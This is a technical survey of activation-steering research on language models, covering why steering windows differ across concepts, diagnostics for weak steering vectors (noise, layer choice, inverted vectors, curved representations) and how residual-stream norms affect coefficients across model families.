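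Those targets don't explain the whole gap. If 15 of the 50 low-level concepts never succeeded, the other 35 would average about 15% in Qwen3 1.7B with mean-difference vectors, still well below the 24% for mid-level concepts. Surface features therefore seem to have narrower windows even when the target is feasible.

Individual concepts also differ within each group. Some go from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths, while others change gradually and can be steered successfully over a wide range. The 50 instructions made less difference than the concepts did.

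### Broad and exact versions of the same target

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tests the same target at increasing levels of specificity, which changes fewer things at once than comparing emojis with legal advice. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), each with eight concepts at each of three levels of specificity.

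One personality target is autonomy. The model should sound autonomous at the first level and express autonomy through self-directed choices at the second, and it must use the word "self-authored" at the third. The third-level target is the word "hooray" for enthusiasm and the string "(i.e.," for redundancy.

GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, instruction following and fluency. The main result is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any of them is low. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used. The trained vectors come from RePS, which optimizes the vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

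| Target | Unsteered | Mean difference | RePS | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, broad | 0.52 | 2.58 | 2.97 | 3.25 |
| Personality, intermediate | 0.95 | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.55 |
| Personality, exact | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 3.44 |
| Sentiment, broad | 1.31 | 2.62 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| Sentiment, intermediate | 1.05 | 2.51 | 2.73 | 3.42 |
| Sentiment, exact | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 3.04 |
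| Language features, broad | 0.99 | 2.83 | 2.85 | 3.20 |
| Language features, intermediate | 0.89 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 3.53 |
| Language features, exact | 0.13 | 0.39 | 1.37 | 3.15 |

The domain makes little difference. Averaged over the study's three models, mean-difference steering scores 2.86 on broad language features, 2.82 on broad personality targets and 2.69 on broad sentiment targets. Specificity makes a large difference, but only between intermediate and exact targets. Intermediate targets score about as well as broad ones with mean-difference vectors, while steering toward exact targets barely improves on the unsteered model. This pattern holds for both personality and language features.

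Mean-difference vectors usually have no usable coefficient for exact targets. Xu, Xu and colleagues used validation questions to choose a coefficient for each concept. In Llama, the coefficient was 1, the smallest they chose for any concept, for 19 of the 24 exact targets. Stronger steering often damaged the answers without producing the required word. A vector that points in the wrong direction would explain this better than one that is only too short.

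This may be because the two answers in each of the benchmark's pairs share as much wording as possible. For an exact target, they may differ by little more than one word. If the experimenter averages activations over the whole answer, that word contributes very little, and chance differences between the answers can outweigh its effect.

The RePS results show that the vector, not the behavior, causes some of the failure. In Gemma 2 9B, RePS raised the score for exact personality targets from 0.05 to 2.12, so there is a direction that produces those words. The improvement was much smaller in Llama, and prompting scored higher than both kinds of vector on exact targets in every domain.

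The coefficients chosen for Llama's mean-difference vectors all lie between 3 and 5 for the 16 broad and intermediate personality targets, but range from 2 to 8 for sentiment and from 1 to 7 for language features. Xu, Xu and colleagues had only five validation questions per concept, so individual choices are noisy, but a default coefficient looks safer for personality than for sentiment.

### Why the studies disagree about style

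Style cues have some of the highest peaks in Bas and Novak's sweep, but Fan and colleagues find them the hardest group to steer. In SteerEval, language features are easy or nearly impossible to steer, depending on the level. The studies differ in several ways that could affect these results.

| | Bas and Novak | Fan and colleagues | Xu, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8B | 1.7B to 3B | 7B to 9B |
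| Vector | mean difference | mean difference, classifier | mean difference, RePS and others |
| Layer | 15 for all behaviors | one for all concepts | one per model (12 in Llama) |
| Success | trait score alone | concept in a coherent, relevant answer | concept, instruction and fluency |

The vector method is probably not the main cause. Fan and colleagues found the same order with both of their methods in all three models, and Bas and Novak used mean differences too.

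The choice of layer may explain some of the differences between behaviors. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched over all layers and nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5. Some concepts could be steered well across a broad range of settings, while for others a small change in layer or coefficient ruined the result. The best layer also varied between concepts, so a behavior that seems unsteerable in a study with a fixed layer may be steerable at another. Bas and Novak suspect that syntax may be easier to steer at layers earlier than 15. But layer choice can't easily explain SteerEval's results within one domain, where steering at the same layer of the same model worked well for broad language features and badly for exact ones.

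The success criterion explains more of the differences in window width. Fan and colleagues count an answer made almost entirely of emojis as over-steered, but a judge that looks only for emojis could give it full marks. Such a trait score can keep rising after the text has broken down, just as gloomy words can keep a sentiment score high. This would explain why some formatting traits gained from stronger steering in Bas and Novak's sweep. Coherence fell as the coefficient rose in every category, including style, so those gains do not show that the windows were wide.

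Style also refers to different behaviors across the studies. A formal tone, frequent hedging and high enthusiasm would ordinarily count as style, but Fan and colleagues class them as mid-level, the group that steers best. Bas and Novak use the word for capitalization, punctuation and spacing. Fan and colleagues' results are closer to Bas and Novak's comparison with prompting than to their sweep, since in that comparison double spacing worked but capital letters often scored below the prompting baseline.

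The disagreement over which behaviors have wide windows comes mostly from differences in definitions and scoring. A speaking style can show up almost anywhere in an answer and leaves the model free to choose its words, whereas a single wrong token can break a format rule. Steering hard enough to enforce the rule everywhere can leave the model too little freedom to answer the question.

### Do dispositions steer while knowledge does not?

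Bas and Novak propose a general rule, though the evidence supports a weaker version of it. They argue that steering works for internal dispositions, such as neuroticism or sycophancy, because it changes how the model speaks, but fails for targets that depend on knowledge, such as Marie Curie's biography, because a vector cannot supply the facts.

Many dispositions have usable windows. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception or hardiness and helplessness, from synthetic stories about each side. They tested 1,035 of these pairs by steering three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters at relative strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Almost every pair could be steered, and middle layers had a broad region of effective settings. With one layer and one strength for all pairs in a model, the harmonic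 mean of concept, relevance and fluency scores averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. A shared setting is unlikely to score that well unless the windows of different concepts overlap considerably in relative strength.

The test conditions were favorable, though, because each prompt already concerned the theme of the pair. This should make the concept easier to bring out than with the unrelated instructions that Fan and colleagues used. Many pairs could also have narrow windows without this showing in an average over a thousand pairs.

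Other dispositions respond poorly to steering. Sycophancy barely changed at layer 15 in van der Weij and colleagues' grid search, and persistence had no usable window in Yap's agent. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells (2026) found that directions for the Big Five personality traits were good for detecting the traits but weaker for steering them. Bas and Novak's highest-scoring category is also based on the Big Five, which is another reason its score of 90.8 needs an unsteered baseline for comparison.

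Support for the knowledge half of the rule comes mainly from public figures, since personas fit it poorly. Bas and Novak argue that a pirate persona, like a Marie Curie one, requires specific knowledge, in this case of vocabulary, but their own sweep shows some of the highest peaks for personas. A pirate can use any of many words in almost any answer, whereas a question about Curie's life may have only one correct answer.

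The vector also captures facts poorly because it is an average over 20 questions. A fact that matters for only one of them mostly disappears, leaving what the answers have in common. A prompt keeps the name "Marie Curie" in context at every step, so the model can use it to retrieve whichever fact the question needs. The low score for public figures therefore shows that a mean-difference vector is a poor substitute for a name, but it does not establish that knowledge cannot be steered.

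Two other studies found that steering can work on knowledge under the right conditions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested five families of factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 15, a nonlinear test could detect the concepts, but they did not align with the directions the model uses to choose its next token, and steering had no effect. Steering was substantially more effective for all five families at later layers recommended by the study's diagnostic. Bas and Novak also used a middle layer, so their result for public figures might improve at a later one. But the Gemma experiment measured whether steering raised the probability of a target token, which is much easier than getting a model to answer questions as Marie Curie.

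*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model apply a relation such as "antonym" to a word in the prompt. The vector specifies only the relation, and the antonym itself has to come from what the model has already learned. These vectors steer well when the prompt has the same format as the examples they were extracted from, and less well when the format or language changes. Vectors for the same relation from different formats are nearly perpendicular, so a coefficient that works for open-ended questions may have little effect on multiple-choice ones.

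A target's specificity seems to predict the width of its window better than whether the target is a disposition or knowledge. This fits the results for pirates and public figures, as well as the drop in SteerEval, where a personality trait became almost unsteerable once the model had to express it with one particular word. To separate specificity from knowledge, an experimenter could steer toward Marie Curie at several layers and score her manner and her biographical facts separately, using the same coherence limit. If the facts had no window at any layer, even with a trained vector, Bas and Novak's rule would have much stronger support.

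## How to find out why a behavior barely moves

Sometimes a behavior barely changes across a sweep of coefficients, even though the target doesn't require exact words or facts. The experimenter should first check that the sweep reached coefficients at which the text breaks down, because a short vector has little effect when all the coefficients are small. If the sweep did go that far, five causes are worth checking, starting with the easiest to test. The saved sweep is enough to check the baseline rate and the responses to single inputs. Testing the vector for noise requires only the activations used to compute it. Testing the choice of layer requires new runs of the model, and working out the shape of the concept's representation takes the most effort.

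### The baseline is near its limit

If the behavior's probability is already close to its maximum, raising the coefficient still changes the log-odds but hardly changes the probability, and subtracting the vector has a clear effect. If the log-odds barely change either, there is another cause.

Researchers can be too quick to blame a small effect on a high baseline. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that steering Gemma 2 2B toward "she" raised that word's probability by only 0.012, and attributes this to a baseline of about 0.4. But that baseline leaves room for an increase of about 0.6. The study's full results also list a gain of 0.151 for the same concept, so the 0.012 figure may be wrong.

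### Inputs move in opposite directions

Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 2 on 55% of the questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 45%. The average gain is 0.2, the same as if every question had gained 0.2. A larger coefficient will not help much in the first case, because it makes the decreases larger along with the increases.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for this in 40 datasets of two-option questions, mostly about a persona or an attitude of an AI system. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with CAA vectors and computed steerability, the slope of the logit difference, for each question and each dataset. A question is "anti-steerable" if its slope is negative, meaning the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

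Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half of the questions had negative slopes. The slopes bunched around one value in the datasets that responded well on average, but often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, in those that responded poorly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same in 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share in single datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

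If the share of questions with a negative slope is near 50%, the vector may have no effect, since small random changes would still make about half of the slopes negative. It may also have real effects that cancel out across questions. Tiny slopes suggest the first explanation, and large slopes of both signs suggest the second. The slope for a single question is only a rough guide, though. Tan and colleagues found that the error of the fitted line was often larger than the slope itself.

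Some inputs need a much larger coefficient than others. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts hardly responded to ordinary coefficients. A coefficient of 8 shifted the logit difference on almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. For those prompts, steering starts to work only at coefficients that are already high enough to damage the text.

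#### Biases toward an answer

If many questions move the wrong way, the next step is to sort them by the position and wording of the matching answer. For example, if the average slope is 2.4 when the matching answer is (A) and −2.0 when it is (B), the overall average is 0.2, and the vector is mostly pushing the model toward (A).

Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had randomized the letters, and the "Yes" and "No" answers, in the pairs used to build the vectors. The favored letter varied by dataset. A vector for accepting a change to a neutral goal worked better when the matching answer was B, while a vector for the model's awareness that it handles only text worked better when it was A. Steering toward "Yes" was generally easier than steering toward "No". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained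 in others.

Balancing the letters in the contrasting pairs is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee an unbiased vector. A balanced test set can even hide the bias, because its effects on the two halves cancel in the average. The remedy is to report the slope separately for each letter and each answer word, and to check a few written replies that contain neither.

#### Vectors that work backward

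A vector can also push most inputs the wrong way. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. The vectors separated examples with and without the concept very well, and they pointed toward those with it. But adding them reliably reduced the behavior in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B.

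Inverted vectors matter most for methods that steer many heads at once. Inference-time intervention, an early method of this type, selects the heads whose vectors best separate the examples and applies all of those vectors at once. If some are inverted, they counteract the others, and the total effect can be small.

Torop and colleagues detect inverted vectors without generating any text. They steer one head and measure what happens in later heads that also separate the concept well:

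response = (mean change in the later head's projection) / (its normal standard deviation)

To check whether a vector is inverted, an experimenter can add it in the first head and measure the projection in each later head, which is the inner product of that head's output with the head's own concept vector. If adding the vector lowers these projections, it is probably inverted and the experimenter should reverse its sign. Doing this improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

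For a single vector in the residual stream, a simpler test is to check the slope on each question, since the sweep already covers both signs. If the slope is clearly negative on most questions, the behavior can be steered with the opposite sign.

### The vector is noisy

The difference between the two recordings in a contrasting pair contains the behavior along with whatever else differs between them. Write μ for the average difference over an unlimited supply of pairs, and σ² for the mean squared length of the deviations from it. Averaging N pairs leaves deviations with a squared length of about σ²/N. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these are nearly perpendicular to μ, so

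‖v‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + σ²/N

cos(v, μ) ≈ ‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + σ²/N)

Take an invented behavior for which σ² is 20 times ‖μ‖².

| Pairs | Cosine with μ | Length relative to μ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

A vector from ten pairs contains about as much of μ as one from 250 pairs, so at a given coefficient it should move the behavior by about the same amount. But the ten-pair vector also has a lot of extra length, which can only disturb the model. Using more pairs should therefore raise the breaking point and leave the onset roughly unchanged, as long as nobody rescales the vectors.

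This fits Bas and Novak's result for a vegan persona, where larger datasets raised both the best coefficient and the one at which quality collapsed. They also note that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew, as the formula predicts. The shorter vector therefore explains part of the higher tolerance, but the vectors also became better, since steering quality improved. The result covers one persona in one model.

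#### How many pairs are enough

Most results settle at about 100 pairs. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and more pairs, and found little further gain beyond 80 to 100. They also measured accuracy on MMLU with the vectors added at coefficient 2. These are the changes relative to the unsteered model:

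| Pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 13 | +3.6% | −9.3% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Going from one pair to a handful removes most of the damage in both models. Some tasks need fewer than 100 pairs. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered pruned reasoning models, which often fail to finish their answers, and found that 50 examples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set. With any of these set sizes, one model finished 53 to 58% of its answers on a coding benchmark, up from 34% without steering.

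Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors computed from small samples with vectors computed from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 behaviors, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These sample sizes are poor guides for a behavior that barely moves, because the vectors converged more slowly for the behaviors that steered worst. The small samples also came from the same 500 pairs, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is.

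The experimenter can test a specific vector by splitting its pairs at random into two halves, building a vector from each and computing their cosine, r. Under the noise model above, the cosine between the full vector and μ is about

√(2r / (1 + r))

If the vectors from the two halves have a cosine r of 0.71, the full vector's cosine with the noise-free vector is about 0.91, and noise is unlikely to be the main problem. If r is 0.2, the full vector's cosine is only about 0.58, so it makes sense to collect more pairs. If r then rises as the dataset grows and the text stays coherent at larger coefficients, noise was the problem.

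#### Stable vectors that still do little

A vector can be nearly free of noise and still steer badly. The thesis compared seven kinds of training prompt, some of which told the model to show or avoid the behavior. When the contrast came from these instructions and the prompts contained no answer, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs in most datasets. These vectors steered no better than the ones from ordinary questions with answers.

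Vectors for the same behavior from different prompt types also pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. So if a vector is stable and the behavior still barely moves, rewording the prompts is unlikely to help.

The test prompts may also be too different from the training pairs. Hao and colleagues built vectors from multiple-choice questions and found that steering made no obvious difference on average on prompts that resemble what real users write. Tan and colleagues tested a smaller change, only adding an instruction to the user's message or the system prompt. Steerability before and after that change had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 and 0.69 in Qwen. Running the vector on held-out questions of the same kind as the training pairs can help identify the cause. If it works there, the behavior can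 be steered, but the vector doesn't transfer well to the new prompts.

### The layer does not make the concept available

A model can hold information at a layer in a form that a mean-difference vector cannot use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures this with an accessibility score, A_lin, which requires no training or steering. The score uses the logit lens, which treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final one.

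1. Write prompts with known one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", which should continue with "France".
2. Run the model once on each prompt and save the residual stream at the last token after every layer.
3. Apply the model's final normalization and its output matrix to each saved stream. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the remaining layers did not exist.
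4. For each layer, count the share of prompts on which the correct answer has the highest score.

In symbols, with W for the output matrix, hᵢ for the stream on prompt i at layer ℓ, and tᵢ for the correct token,

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts i for which argmax W·norm(hᵢ) = tᵢ

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0. On 831 arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 =", the score is zero at every layer up to and including 19, and 0.004 at layer 20. It then jumps to 0.264, 0.545 and 0.686 at layers 21, 22 and 23, and falls slightly after that. Chance is practically zero, because the correct token has to rank above about 256,000 others.

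#### How well the score predicts steering

The study compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, similar templates and about the same number of prompts for each answer. For each concept, it recorded the highest score at any layer and the largest increase in the target token's probability from adding the mean-difference vector. Across five models, from Pythia 2.8B to Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between these two measures was 0.86 to 0.91. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 2B.

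| Concept and answers | Highest A_lin | Largest gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Continent (Europe, Asia) | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Material (metal, wood) | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Parity (even, odd) | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Phase (solid, liquid) | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Sentiment (positive, negative) | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| Size (big, small) | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Weight (heavy, light) | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The study's rule of thumb is that steering will do almost nothing if the highest score is below 0.05 and will probably work if it is above 0.1. The score is more useful for ruling concepts out than for ranking the rest. Many concepts have both a score and a gain near zero, which raises the correlation between the two. Among concepts that score above 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

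Steering for parity fails even though parity passes the threshold. To find out why, the study applied the output matrix to the steering vector to see which tokens it directly favors. The word "odd" ranked below 13,000th, so the vector barely pushed toward its target. This is a quick extra check for any concept with a one-word answer.

Vector length also explains part of the parity result. The parity vector had a length of 13.9, compared with 112.5 for continent, and the study added both without rescaling. The parity vector therefore disturbed unrelated prompts far less, with a KL divergence of 0.002 against 0.059. If the gain grows in proportion to the coefficient and the divergence with its square, parity could take a coefficient about 5.4 times as large before it disturbed unrelated prompts as much as continent did. Its gain would then be roughly 0.03, still only a sixth of the gain for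 continent, so parity steers badly even after allowing for vector length.

#### Telling a wrong layer from a missing concept

A low score can mean that the model lacks the information or holds it in another form. To tell which, the study trains a small neural network to correct the saved stream before the output matrix is applied. If the network also fails, the concept is not available at that layer, and no steering method is likely to work there. If the network succeeds despite a low plain score, the information is present but steering with a mean-difference vector can't use it. For geography questions in Gemma 2 2B, the network was right every time at a layer where the plain score (A_lin) was 0.28.

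An ordinary classifier can't replace the A_lin score. In Gemma 2 2B, a logistic regression separated the target answers from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Steering at the layer chosen by classifier accuracy raised the probability of the target in number, letter and calendar sequences by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer with the highest A_lin. The score can be misleading at the final layer. Among the other layers, the one with the highest A_lin was the best or almost the best for steering in all five of the study's main concept families.

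If the same vector method fails at one layer and works at another, the layer is the problem. In one of the study's demonstrations, steering Gemma 2 2B from London toward Paris at layer 13, the usual middle choice, did not change the completions. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris.

#### Why the score suits facts better than dispositions

The score works only when a prompt has one correct next token, and there is no such token for sycophancy or a formal tone. It may also understate how well steering changes sentiment, because predicting the word "positive" is a different task from writing cheerfully. Sentiment gained only 0.019 in Gemma 2 2B, although it is among the easier things to change in written text.

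The score and steering experiments also favor different layers. In every transformer tested, the score stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers. Tan and colleagues got their best steering results well before that point, at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen 1.5 14B. The difference probably arises because later layers can turn a disposition into suitable words, while the score counts only what the output matrix could decode immediately. A near-zero score at a middle layer is therefore only weak evidence that steering a disposition there will fail.

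For dispositions, sweeping the layers is safer. Tan and colleagues did this for the ten worst datasets in each model, and for almost all of them the best layer was the one already in use. A badly chosen layer was therefore rarely the reason for failure, at least in that collection. For refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* switched to measuring how well the refusal vector separated harmful from harmless prompts. Across layers, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect.

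### The concept has no single direction

If the vector is stable and no layer works well, the concept may not correspond to a single direction. You can check this with the contrasting pairs before doing any more steering. One of the two measures *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair. It approaches 1 if all pairs differ in the same way and is low if they differ in unrelated ways.

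The discriminability index, d′, measures how well the vector separates the two kinds of example. The program projects every recording onto the steering direction, which turns it into a single number, and then computes

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

A value of 4 means the two averages lie four standard deviations apart, so the groups barely overlap, while at 0.5 they overlap heavily. In the 36 datasets, higher values of either measure were associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

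Low agreement has several possible causes, and more pairs help with only one of them. If the pairs share a direction but are noisy, averaging more of them will eventually recover it. If they contain two distinct behaviors, the average will fall between them however many pairs there are. Suppose half of the differences point in one direction and the other half, equally long, point at right angles to it. The average then has 71% of their length and a cosine of 0.71 with each group. If the groups point in opposite directions, they cancel completely.

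To look for such a split, the experimenter can compute the cosine between each pair difference and every other. High cosines within two groups and low cosines between them suggest two behaviors. The experimenter can then build a vector from each group and test it on the matching questions. Similarly, steering sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B worked best with different vectors for agreement with opinions and agreement with false claims. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the model may represent some unsteerable behaviors as several separate ones, which would fit the two clusters of slopes in their weak datasets.

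#### Concepts that follow a curve

The right steering direction can also change as the activations move. If examples of a concept lie on an arc, a straight vector from one end to the other leaves the arc in between, and steering past the far end moves the activations away from the arc again.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to measure this. They trained several small neural networks to compress the activations for a concept and reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of examples they then compared the shortest route that stays close to real activations, d_geo, with the straight-line distance between the compressed versions, d_Euc:

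R = d_geo / d_Euc

A flat representation should give a ratio R near 1. The ratios were often well above that, and they differed between concepts such as power seeking and accepting correction. This suggests curvature, but other things can also raise R. The networks can stretch distances even if the representation is flat. The method also makes routes longer wherever the networks disagree, which may happen just because there are few examples nearby.

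Curved steering gives a more direct test. Raval and colleagues map the activations into a space that includes products of their entries, take a straight step there and map the result back, which traces a curve in the original space. They then restore the part of the activation that the mapping left out. On artificial data with known curvature, curved steering got closer to the target than straight steering when the curvature was high, and strayed about a third as far from the data. It also outperformed straight steering on a range of traits in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini, especially where the measured curvature was higher.

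The telltale sign of a curve is that a curved steering method clearly beats a straight one at the same level of coherence. It makes sense to test for a curve last, because low directional agreement can also come from a noisy vector, a poor layer or a split concept, which are all easier to test.

### Why one measure of separation predicted nothing

Bas and Novak concluded that the separation between positive and negative examples does not predict steering success. Across their 50 behaviors, the correlation was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. This seems to contradict the results of Braun and of Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, the paper by Bhattarai and Alhanai, tested four measures on 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

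Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

Here μ is the steering vector, and the total variance adds up the spread of the activations in every dimension.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Raw separation (Bas and Novak) | size of the gap alone | −0.045 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | gap relative to the spread within each group | 0.69 to 0.82 |
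| Directional agreement | whether the pairs differ in the same direction | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | how easily random projections separate the groups | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | how many dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The most important difference between the signal-to-noise ratio and the raw separation is that the ratio accounts for the spread within each group. A gap of 10 units is large if the activations within each group vary by 2 units and negligible if they vary by 100, but the raw separation is 10 in both cases. Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial data in which they knew the true direction of the concept. In that data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction. This supports the explanation that the ratio predicts steering because it indicates whether the vector points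 in the right direction.

It is unclear whether Bas and Novak measured a gap between activations. They first describe their measurement that way, but in their list of statistical tests they refer to a difference in trait expression between the two sets of examples. That difference would show how strongly the training texts differ in behavior, but not the geometry of their activations.

The studies also define success differently. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered answers, which again leaves out the unsteered score. If that average covered their whole range of coefficients from 1 to 20, a larger gap would raise scores at low coefficients and reduce them at high ones, because a longer vector breaks the text at a lower coefficient. These effects could easily cancel out.

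Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Tan and colleagues, used the slope of the logit difference. This measure favors long vectors, which add more per unit of coefficient. The signal-to-noise ratio has the vector's squared length in its numerator, so part of its success may come from length alone. Directional agreement is less affected because a cosine does not depend on length. In Braun's results, agreement also predicted how many questions move the wrong way. Length is less likely to explain this, because rescaling a vector mostly changes the size of a question's response, not its sign.

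Even a good separation measure can mispredict the effect of an individual vector. The inverted vectors of Torop and colleagues separate the examples very well but steer the model in the wrong direction, so a short sweep over positive and negative coefficients is still necessary.

None of these comparisons measured a breaking point. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that better separation might come with less fluent text. A high signal-to-noise ratio is evidence that a behavior will respond, probably at a low coefficient, but not that its usable range is wide. A fair test would compute all the measures on the same activations for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviors, then compare each measure with the largest gain over the unsteered score that steering achieves while the text stays coherent.

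## How windows differ between model families of similar size

Much of the gap in steering coefficients between model families of similar size arises because some families have residual stream activations with much larger norms than others. The rest comes from differences in how the models respond to steering. At the same steering strength relative to the activation norm, one model writes normally while another becomes incoherent.

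### A twentyfold gap in coefficients

In the 150-concept study by Fan and colleagues, classifier vectors needed coefficients more than 20 times larger in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 3B. In those two models, they also needed coefficients about 20 times larger than mean-difference vectors did for a comparable effect.

Classifier vectors make differences in scale look larger than they are. The steering vector in this case is the classifier's list of weights. Suppose two models represent a concept identically, except that every activation in the second is k times as long. The second model's classifier then needs weights only 1/k as large to reach the same sums, while its residual stream needs a push k times as long. The coefficient has to make up for both:

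α₂ / α₁ = k · k = k²

A 20-fold gap in coefficients would therefore require residual streams whose lengths differ by a factor k of only about 4.5. If training stops before the weights settle, the gap may be closer to k than to k². Mean-difference vectors avoid this problem because they grow with the activations, so the same coefficient suits both models.

Actual residual streams differ in length by more than that. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured average lengths halfway through four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B, 10.4 in Mistral 7B, 267 in Qwen2.5 7B and 403 in Gemma 2 9B. Fan and colleagues used smaller models and do not report these lengths, so differences in length are a likely but unproven explanation for the gap they found.

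The size of the coefficient is also a poor guide to how well steering works. With classifier vectors, 23.2% of steered answers succeeded in Gemma, 18.4% in Llama and 10.7% in Qwen. Gemma's and Llama's coefficients differ 20-fold, yet Gemma's success rate is closer to Llama's than to Qwen's.

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steered with single features from sparse autoencoders, using coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. Longer residual stream vectors in Gemma would explain this gap better than the paper's main explanation, which is that one autoencoder keeps its feature vectors at length 1 and the other does not. The paper's steering formula divides every vector by its own length before applying the coefficient, which removes that difference.

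Siu and colleagues used coefficients no larger than 3 on vectors of length 1 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and this shared range may have skewed their comparison of the models. If the residual streams they steered were about as long as the ones Bhandari and Wade measured, a coefficient of 3 gives a relative strength of 0.32 in Llama and only 0.011 in Qwen. Siu and colleagues conclude that success depends on the combination of method, model and behavior, but for the methods that add a vector, the shared range could account for part of the difference between models.

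There is a good reason to correct for the length of the residual stream. Because of normalization, each layer responds mainly to the direction of h + αv. For a positive coefficient, this is the direction of

h/‖h‖ + η·v/‖v‖

If two models differed only in the overall scale of their residual streams, the same η would have the same effect in both. An activation's length also contains little information about the text. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, a classifier that classified film reviews using Llama 3.1 8B's activations was 88.9% accurate, with or without rescaling every activation to length 1. Using the length alone, its accuracy was 53.9%, close to chance.

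An average length is accurate enough for this purpose. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured lengths in eight models and found a standard deviation of at most 15% of the mean after the first three layers.

### Do all families break at the same relative strength?

One informal experiment suggests that models from different families break down at roughly similar steering strengths. It added safety vectors to many layers of four instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and scaled the vector at each layer in proportion to the norm of the residual stream. All four models became safer at a multiplier of 1 and collapsed at 3. Each model's breaking point could lie anywhere between those values, so the breaking points could still differ almost threefold.

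Bhandari and Wade built vectors from pairs of verbose and terse answers, scaled them to unit norm, and added them at the last token during generation. They counted an output as a failure if it got stuck in repetition or had not ended after 2,048 tokens. The table shows the coefficients at which failures stayed rare, both as raw values and divided by the norm of the residual stream.

| Model | Residual stream length | Coefficients with few failures | Relative strength, with sign |
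|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | −0.64 to 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
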